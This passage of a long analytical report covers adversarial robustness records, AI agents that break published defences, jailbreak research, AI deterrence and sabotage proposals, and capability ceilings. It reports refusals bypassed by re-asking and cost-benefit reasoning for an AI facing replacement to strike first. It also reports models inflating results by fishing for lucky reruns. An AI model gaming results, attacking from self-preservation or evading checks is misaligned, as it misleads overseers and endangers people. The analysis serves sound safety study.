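Some of the alterations had changed what the picture shows. Using GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the researchers classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because the original label no longer fit. For example, after the attack, people no longer agreed that one image of a horse showed a horse. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the classifier. Without the invalid images, the classifier's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human score to 96.46%.

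The match between 90% and 90.46% is suggestive, but three judges from the research team are a very small sample. The attack also targeted the classifier, and people might do worse against an attack aimed at them. The number of invalid images may also grow as classifiers improve, which would lower the practical limit. Earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that people are easier to fool with images made to attack a robust network.

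The rules allow a score above 90%. A classifier that had memorised the test set could trace each altered picture back to its original, provided that no two originals with different labels were within 16 of each other in every colour value, but it would be useless on new pictures. The 90% is therefore an estimate of what a classifier can achieve by recognising what is in the picture, rather than a game value like the draw in checkers.

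### Why the record stopped rising

A flaw in the test explains part of the shortfall, since the 727 invalid images make up 28% of the record holder's failures. People could still recognise the other 1,902 images it got wrong, so most of the shortfall is a real weakness of the classifier.

A true ceiling is a poor explanation for a score of 73.71%, because even the study that predicts a ceiling puts it about 16 points higher. Results on CIFAR-100, a similar test with 100 classes, also suggest that a ceiling is not the cause. The best score there, 42.66%, has stood since 2023, according to the RobustBench list for that test, so the two records stopped rising at about the same time even though the scores are far apart.

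The remaining explanations are money and interest. As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard had no entries from 2025 or 2026, which could also mean that few people still submit results. Researchers still invent defences. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares several on a medium-sized network, where they score around 50%. Such experiments are affordable and can show that an idea works, but they don't come close to the record. To beat it, a team would probably have to spend at least as much as Bartoldson and colleagues did, on a test with tiny pictures and no commercial use. If someone spent a hundred times as much and the score still didn't improve, the case for a ceiling would be much stronger.

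The evidence of a ceiling is better for attacks, at least against adversarially trained classifiers. Madry and colleagues' classifier scored 47% against the attacks of 2018 and 44% against today's. A newer attack lowered the best CIFAR-100 score from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. For one classifier on the CIFAR-10 list, a mathematical proof guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack already brings it down to 32.64%, so no future attack within the rules can lower it by more than 0.4 points. However, making this guarantee possible reduced the classifier's ordinary accuracy, and it labels only 45% of unaltered images correctly.

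### AI agents that break defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, since each defence needed its own. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can devise these attacks. An agent receives a published defence with its code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the permitted limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack.

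The researchers searched more than 600,000 papers for defences and tried to run the code of 211 that met their criteria. Most of it no longer worked, leaving 51 usable implementations, which resemble real software. They also added 24 defences that resemble capture-the-flag tasks. These came from a self-study course and are published ideas rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the first version of the study, from March 2025. The others come from the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented that July, which has the newest scores.

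| Attacker | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Claude Opus 4 broke only one more of the 24 simplified defences than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but it broke more than twice as many of the real ones. Anyone who looked only at the simplified set would have thought progress had stalled.

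The unbroken defences survived mostly because their code was awkward to work with. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 real defences, and in 29 of those it never obtained a usable gradient, so it hadn't really begun to attack. No model in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that release. Many of the ties in the live hacking contests also came from unfinished attacks.

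Such obstacles don't last. The agents of early 2025 cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, and they were all far less capable than the models that broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in 2026. Today's models would very probably break far more than 37%. They might also recall some published attacks from their training data, although giving the 2025 models the relevant attack paper hardly improved their results.

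A high score would mean that agents can do what took specialists months in 2018 and 2020. They might still be unable to beat well-executed adversarial training, which human experts have made very little progress against since 2018.

### Harder contests with language models

The contest over image classifiers has unusually clear rules about which alterations are allowed and which labels are correct. A program can also search for the worst alteration better than any person can. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the clear rules made this "toy" problem easier than the ones researchers now study, but they still consider it largely unsolved.

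Defenders of language models want to prevent harmful answers, but nobody has a formal definition of harm. Attackers may type anything, so there is no limit comparable to the 8 steps of colour allowed in image attacks. Text also has no smooth gradient for automatic searches to follow, and skilled people still find attacks that these searches miss. Researchers often have to use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that model can be wrong or be fooled by an attack. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of research could pass without meaningful progress.

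The aggregate results so far support them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past all 12 published language-model defences they tested. Their attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. *Claudini* reports that AI agents have since devised attacks stronger than the existing ones.

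A system whose robustness is harder to measure isn't always harder to defend. Rando and colleagues complain that companies keep their models private and change them without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Attackers face the same difficulty because, as with a private Go program, they have no fixed target to study.

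## Whether evenly matched AI systems would deter each other

Two evenly matched AI systems might leave each other alone because neither could expect to win, but only if striking first brings little advantage and a failed attack leaves the attacker worse off. Most research on deterrence concerns states, whose leaders have a lot to lose, so it may not apply to an AI system with aims of its own.

### What the argument from parity needs

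Equal strength does not always make a decisive win unlikely. In Connect Four, two perfect players are equally strong, but whoever moves first wins. This is a counterexample to the first step of the argument from parity, which infers that if two sides are equally strong, neither is likely to win decisively. The argument then concludes that an attacker would lose more on average than it gained, so both sides hold back.

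Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, examined when states can safely hold back. The security dilemma is that many steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, for example, but the same navy could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. The dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence, and when other states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

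| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations look alike | Most dangerous: even peaceful states arm for attack | States threaten each other somewhat, but all can be fairly safe |
| Preparations look different | Aggression is possible, but others get a warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

Jervis comes closest to the argument from parity when he writes that aggression is "next to impossible" if defence has a big enough advantage and the states are of roughly equal size. Equal size alone isn't enough. Before the First World War, European leaders believed that whoever attacked first would gain an overwhelming advantage, so each side had a reason to strike first. Trenches and machine guns soon produced a deadlock that proved them wrong, but the belief had already added to the pressure for war.

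Hacking mostly belongs in the top row of the table, because searching for flaws to repair is the same work as searching for flaws to exploit. A government that sees a rival train a model to find flaws can't tell whether the rival will repair or exploit them. Machine-checked proofs are an exception, since proving your own software safe doesn't help you attack anyone else's.

Jervis also warns about weapons that an enemy can destroy before their owner uses them, because the owner has to use them quickly. An attacker who knows of an undisclosed software flaw has a similar reason to exploit it soon, since the other side may find and repair it at any time.

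### When striking first pays

Suppose a win is worth 10, a loss costs 20 and a draw changes nothing. If 95% of contests end in draws and each side wins half of the rest, an attack is worth

0.025 × 10 − 0.025 × 20 = −0.25

on average, so neither side should attack. Now suppose that striking first changes the odds to a 30% chance of winning, 65% of a draw and 5% of losing. The attack is then worth

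0.30 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 2.

The two sides are still equally strong, and most attacks still end in a draw, but attacking pays. The side that waits and gets hit can expect to lose 5.5. If both attack at the same moment and their advantages cancel out, the original odds apply, and each side's average results are these:

| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −5.5 |
| Attack | +2 | −0.25 |

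Each side does better by attacking, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both waited. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Players can learn to cooperate if they expect to keep meeting indefinitely, but a decisive first strike might prevent any later encounter.

The draw rate matters less than one might expect. If *D* is the draw rate and *w* is the attacker's share of the wins, an attack is worth

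(1 − *D*)(30*w* − 20).

The attacker gains on average whenever it wins more than two-thirds of the decisive contests. A higher draw rate makes the average gain or loss smaller, but an attacker that gains on average will still do so unless every contest is a draw. Even at a draw rate of 95%, an attacker that wins four out of five decisive contests gains 0.2 on average. The first move then favors the attacker, much as a biased opening favors one side in engine chess.

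Retaliation can change the result by punishing failed attacks. In the example where attacking is worth 2, the gain disappears if the attacker loses more than about 3.1 each time an attack ends in a draw.

By contrast, Karl Mueller argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that good defences don't deter an attacker who loses almost nothing by trying and failing, however small the chance of success. With no penalty for losing, even a 2.5% chance of a win worth 10 makes an attack worthwhile. Many cyberattacks are cheap, and a victim who can't identify the attacker can't credibly threaten to punish it.

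An attacker may also have little left to lose. If an AI system expected its developers to replace it soon, it might count a loss as only −5, and an attack at even odds would then gain it 0.125 on average. Jervis gives the human example of a hunter who grabs the nearest rabbit because he is starving and can't wait for others to help him catch a stag.

Two sides that both prefer peace may still attack out of fear. Suppose peace is worth 0, suffering the first strike is worth −2, and striking first, which brings a 15% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing, is worth −0.5. Neither side wants to attack a rival that will wait. But if striking first forestalls the rival's attack, a side does better to strike when it thinks the chance of that attack is above 25%. Each side knows the other is making the same calculation, which makes both more afraid.

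### Deterrence between unequal powers

Deterrence doesn't require parity. Jervis notes that states can't defend themselves against nuclear weapons, but an attack still makes no sense if the victim could still destroy the attacker afterwards. When both sides have this ability, called a second-strike capability, they are about as secure as they would be with strong defences.

In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea. It has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon doubts that advanced AI will change this. A state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, choose its plans at random or smuggle weapons into a rival's territory. An attacker would also have to destroy nearly every weapon on the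 first attempt, without a realistic test beforehand.

Because a disarming strike is hard to test, there is strong reason not to be confident that it would work, but leaders may mistakenly believe it would and act on that belief. Nuclear weapons also do little to deter minor attacks. Mueller expects subtle or ambiguous attacks below some threshold to carry little risk of nuclear retaliation, though nobody can be sure in advance where that threshold is. Most hacking probably falls below it.

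### Has the balance been stable?

Some people in forum discussions of AI risk argue that the offence-defence balance rarely changes much, even when technology does. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet neither hackers nor defenders have gained a decisive advantage. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of people who died in wars fluctuated widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend.

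One proposed explanation is that every attacker also has to defend. Hackers need to secure their own computers, and an invading army has to hold the land it takes. A technology that makes attack easier therefore helps attackers but also leaves them more vulnerable to attack.

Defenders also adapt. Accurate rifles made it possible to shoot a president from half a kilometre away, so bodyguards adopted armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would be willing to pay almost $10 billion to stop them. The lasting cost of a new weapon to its targets is then the price of the cheapest defence against it, provided that a defence exists and arrives in time.

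Critics in the same discussions reply that cannon made many castles obsolete, and that machine guns later favoured defenders. They also consider war deaths a poor measure, because many other factors affect how often and how intensely countries fight. Even if the balance between states stayed the same, modern weapons would let one person kill far more people than before.

Others reply that one side could be wiped out too quickly to adapt. Foxes and rabbits can coexist for a long time in a large territory where rabbits can hide, but in a small sealed environment one species often dies out. Likewise, if AI helped someone release a deadly engineered disease, people might have no chance to adapt.

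The historical record supports the critics' claim that the balance between attack and defense shifts. The historian John Nef, whom Jervis quotes, describes European fortresses as increasingly hard to capture from the twelfth to the late thirteenth century. Firearms gave attackers the advantage from the end of the fifteenth century, and defenders regained much of the lost ground only in the seventeenth, well over a century later. The record is weak evidence about irreversible losses, because it can't include a disaster that nobody survived to describe.

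### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja defend it against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly everything) could dominate all others. Its rivals couldn't trust it to hold back and would also be in danger if it lost control of the system, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

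Sabotage could range from secretly disrupting a model's training to physically attacking data centres. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and Khoja's term for AI systems developing their successors without human researchers.

The threat works by keeping any state from getting too far ahead, so it has to take effect long before AI reaches a ceiling. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation. MAIM doesn't require rivals to have equally capable AI, because a state with weaker AI may still be able to damage a rival's data centres. Its supporters hope it will hold for some years, until states can agree on a system with better verification.

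### Objections to MAIM

One objection to MAIM is that states won't know when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in nuclear deterrence, the attack that triggers retaliation is unmistakable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a red line, and that vague threats can work too. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no cyberattack has yet taken down the US power grid. This is only weak evidence that vague threats work, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone.

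Even a clear red line is of little use if nobody can tell when a rival has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials with a strong model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Work spread across many laboratories is even harder to track, and a sudden breakthrough might leave no time to respond.

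A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how serious false alarms could be. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. Spies notice 90% of the time if it is, and raise a false alarm 5% of the time if it isn't. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%.

Nearly three-quarters of alarms would be false, and a state that acted on each one would usually attack a harmless project.

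Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to inspect each other's data centres, discuss red lines and begin with milder forms of sabotage. They also say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They are right that MAIM didn't create the problem, but a policy of striking early makes errors of judgement more dangerous. The inspections would help most, but rivals would have to agree to them.

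Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that sabotage might not deter a determined state. The state loses its project if a rival destroys it, but it also loses the project if it gives in. Let *V* be the value of success, *s* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *K* any further cost of being sabotaged. Racing ahead is worth

(1 − *s*)*V* − *sK*,

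compared with zero for stopping. If sabotage works 90% of the time and has no further cost, racing is still worth 0.1*V*. To deter the state, *K* has to exceed a ninth of *V*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defying the threat would be costly, because the state would have to protect its data centres and might provoke further escalation. Even if it raced ahead anyway, they argue, these costs would slow it down.

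The two sides also disagree about whether sabotage is feasible. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects vulnerable because data centres are large and hard to put underground, laboratories have lax security, and chip supply chains are fragile. Both claims could be true if a state can delay a project for months but not stop it.

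### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War superpowers avoided direct war because neither could escape retaliation by striking first. Under MAIM, each side keeps threatening to strike first, and AI projects must stay vulnerable for the threat to work.

His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence on each other's progress, and keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. The fourth and most important part is resilience, which means dispersing and protecting data centres, securing critical infrastructure and preparing society to keep working through disruptions. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning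 the race or slowing it down.

Resilience could remove the incentive to attack in the first-strike example. If better protection cut the attacker's chance of winning from 30% to below 10%, with the chance of losing still at 5%, attacking would no longer be worthwhile, even if nobody made threats or could identify the attacker. Jervis likewise found that states can safely trust each other more when a surprise attack can't destroy them.

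The plan depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually, at different times in different fields, so that a state that fell behind in one area would have time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think that an intelligence recursion could quickly put one state far ahead, and that promises and hardened infrastructure might not protect the others. The choice between the two plans therefore depends heavily on how quickly a leader could pull away. Resilience is worth having in either case, but protecting data centres conflicts with MAIM, under which states are meant to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

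### If the leader stalls

If the leading AI developer reached a ceiling, its rivals could catch up, which might ease their fear of permanent domination. But while the gap was closing, the leader could have more reason to attack. Mueller warns that a state with advanced AI might do so to preserve its advantage.

Suppose an attack is worth 2 to the leader today, at the favourable odds in the example, and parity will reduce that to −0.25. A leader who expects lasting peace has little reason to attack, but one who thinks a conflict is inevitable would rather fight now. The risk of an attack may therefore be higher as parity approaches than after it arrives.

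Stability would be more likely if everyone could see that progress had stopped. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about rivals' abilities causes more instability than the abilities themselves. But flat scores are unreliable evidence of a ceiling. The best score for robust image classifiers, for example, rose again after two flat years. A state could mistake a pause for a ceiling, relax and then fall behind.

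### Parity among many actors

Many AI developers can also catch up. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it later. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two such models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. AISI tested the models on 70 short hacking tasks and on its simulated networks, including The Last Ones.

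| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI estimates the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The network results are weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. AISI also cautions that the open-weight models haven't yet had to match the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

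The same lag in months can mean a large or small gap in skill, depending on how fast the leaders are improving. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI earlier estimated, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the leading models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the others can. If the leaders stalled and the others kept improving at the same pace, the gap would close in 4 to 7 months.

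Cost wouldn't stop many people from using AI to attack networks. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the two Claude Opus models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

Two rival governments can watch each other, negotiate and threaten to retaliate. None of this works well against thousands of anonymous users, some of whom have little to lose. If each actor has a 0.1% chance of launching a serious attack in a given year despite the risks, the chance of at least one attack that year is 0.2% with two actors and 63% with a thousand.

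A defender also has to hold off every attacker. If each of a hundred independent attackers has only a 2.5% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one will succeed. A defender with an equally good model can therefore draw nearly every contest and still suffer serious harm.

Having many capable actors has some advantages. Defenders can use open-weight models too, and several actors could combine against an aggressor if they could identify it and agree on what to do. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups gaining access to weapons of mass destruction than about one state dominating the rest. He thinks the United States and China may share an interest in limiting that access, but he expects this to be much harder than limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, because the biological research that could produce weapons also has enormous benefits.

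## Whether safety plans should count on a capability ceiling

A safety plan shouldn't depend on AI progress stopping by itself, because nobody has good evidence that it would stop at a safe level. Such a plan needs four things to be true:

1. AI progress flattens.
2. It flattens before AI becomes dangerous.
3. Defences hold against AI at that level.
4. The world gets through the years before then without a disaster.

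The plan can be a poor bet even if each of these looks likely. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

### The case for expecting limits

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the idea that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person by repeatedly using its gains in intelligence to improve itself. Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind this idea lack sufficient support, even from its leading philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom.

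Bostrom describes the speed of progress as

d*I*/d*t* = effort / recalcitrance,

where *I* is the system's intelligence and recalcitrance is how hard it is to raise *I* further. According to *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom suggests from past progress in hardware and software that intelligence has been doubling every 18 months, so recalcitrance must be falling as systems get smarter. Thorstad replies that better hardware has brought diminishing returns in intelligence over the last fifty years, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

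Chess gives Thorstad some support, since doubling the thinking time helped Stockfish 14 much less than it helped older engines. But whether returns diminish can depend on the scale used to measure them. The old engine Fruit gained about 120 Elo points each time its thinking time doubled. That looks like a diminishing return in points, but 120 points also double a player's odds under the Elo formula, so Fruit's odds grew roughly in proportion to its thinking time. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is hard to tell from the historical record whether its returns diminish.

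Research also depends on physical experiments, so even fully automated researchers would have to wait for results. i-SCOOP summarises a Google DeepMind position paper on routes to superintelligence, in which self-improvement could either accelerate without limit or taper into an S-curve. It would taper if experiments, chip manufacturing or money couldn't keep up.

In *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Decrypt reports that Google DeepMind's progress had not sped up noticeably by October 2026. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

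A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI took over work from people without raising the overall pace, or if the pace picked up after the October report. Neither statement supports a ceiling, because an index that rises steadily hasn't flattened.

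The research group Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI can do research alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline, then compared their results with those of a recent human-designed technique that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, but its method slowed training. The figure was 15% at similar running times and without the gains from rerunning near-identical experiments. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

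Both models also inflated their results by repeating near-identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People would therefore have to check all such research carefully, which removes part of the benefit of automating it. Newer models probably knew the human technique from their training data and still didn't fully match it, so carrying out an idea was difficult too.

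Results on ordinary office work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the organisation's standard for an employee on Epoch's own tasks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but that in much of AI research it isn't.

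These results are good evidence that AI could not yet run its own research in 2026, but weak evidence of a lasting limit. Epoch tested only one research problem, and Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast, with recent models scoring far better than those available a year earlier would have.

### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

Even if Thorstad is right about diminishing returns, progress may never level off. Suppose AI does all the research, so that effort is proportional to *I*, and suppose that recalcitrance grows as *I*^β. Bostrom's equation becomes

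d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*^(1−β),

where *c* is a constant.

| β | What happens to recalcitrance when *I* doubles | How *I* grows |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | halves | without limit in a finite time |
| 0 | stays the same | exponentially |
| ½ | rises by 41% | with the square of time |
| 1 | doubles | in a straight line |
| 2 | quadruples | with the square root of time |

Only β = −1 gives the explosion that Thorstad disputes, but *I* keeps growing in every row. With β = 1, an AI that doubled its intelligence in two years would need 18 years to reach ten times its starting level. This slower growth would give people much more time to prepare, but it wouldn't protect them from whatever AI can do at that level. Diminishing returns alone don't imply a ceiling, which would require recalcitrance to become infinite at some finite level of *I*.

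They don't rule out an explosion either. Better AI may also earn more money, which buys more chips, so effort could grow faster than intelligence. If effort grew as *I*³ and recalcitrance doubled with each doubling of *I*, then *I* would grow at a rate proportional to *I*², as in the top row.

One method can also stall while progress continues by another. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that capability comes from larger-scale pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Growing evidence suggested that this approach was reaching its limits, and companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains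 came from later stages of training. SemiAnalysis adds that OpenAI has since solved its pretraining problems, so the limit it had met there wasn't a true ceiling either.

### How high a limit could be

Human intelligence is probably nowhere near the physical limits on computing. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Today's chips may need far more energy than a brain for the same work, but the brain shows that physics allows human-level thought at 20 watts. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and can't copy itself, and computers face neither restriction.

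A limit on skill can be far above human level. The chess engine Leela could start without a rook and still beat grandmasters at blitz, so a ceiling on chess skill wouldn't have protected a human player. Other fields may leave less room for extra skill, and in some, such as weather forecasting, chaos limits what anyone can predict. But a safety plan that relies on a ceiling needs a low one in every field where AI could do serious harm, and AI systems already score near the maximum on several tests of hacking ability.

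### The forecasting record

The record of recent forecasts gives little reason to trust predictions that a ceiling is near. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

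| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
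| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about FrontierMath but still didn't expect scores to reach 97% until 2030. One cause of the error is directly relevant to capability ceilings. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would continue at the faster rate or slow to the earlier one. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two, but the faster rate continued.

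The rows of the table aren't independent tests, because the same faster-than-expected trend could explain all five misses. Forecasters also haven't always underestimated AI. Most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Only one of the five forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled by September came true, which seems to contradict Todd. But the ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions, such as Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold claims like these are more likely than a panel's median to be too optimistic. Five forecasts are also too few to support broad conclusions about forecasting, though they do show that progress can be slower than the most optimistic people expect.

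People who expected AI progress to slow in 2025 were wrong. A record of such underestimates doesn't rule out a later plateau, but a safety plan that depends on a slowdown in a particular year needs better evidence than those forecasters had.

### Defence at the ceiling and the years before it

A real plateau would help defenders somewhat, because they could repair old flaws and train staff without facing a stronger attacking model every few months. But the earlier contests give little reason to assume that defenders would then be safe. Attackers with less computing power kept finding new ways to beat the Go program KataGo, even as programmers repeatedly repaired it.

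The number of attacks can also keep growing after models stop improving. Suppose each attempt against a target has a 0.1% chance of success and an attacker can afford 100 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If the price of running the same model halves every year, the attacker can afford 3,200 attempts after five years, and the chance rises to 96%. Defenders can buy more computing too, so the outcome isn't certain, but a ceiling on skill doesn't limit the number of attackers or attempts.

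A disaster could happen before capabilities plateau. If the chance of one is 2% a year, the total chance is about 10% over five years and 33% over twenty. A slow approach to the ceiling is therefore safer only if people use the extra time to reduce the yearly risk.

People may become less able to monitor AI during those years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities AI needs for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the main current methods of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested. A developer's models could then become dangerous without the developer noticing.

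### Limits that developers agree on

Developers could also impose a limit, whether or not a natural one exists. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

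An agreed limit on capabilities can work even if progress wouldn't level off by itself, but only if all the leading developers comply and have a measurement that tracks danger well enough for them to know when to stop.

Pachocki had suggested such a measurement eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts. Give it a text of *n* tokens, and let *pᵢ* be the probability it gave to the token that actually came in position *i*. The loss and the perplexity are

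*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ* and perplexity = e^*L*.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Better prediction lowers both, and perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of Pachocki's essay. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning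 for signs of trouble.

Perplexity is useful for this purpose because it doesn't saturate as a test with a fixed set of questions does, and because developers can measure it before a model has learned to act as an assistant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December in his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. It doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, and a limit based on it would push developers towards more of that kind of training.

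### Equal loss and unequal ability

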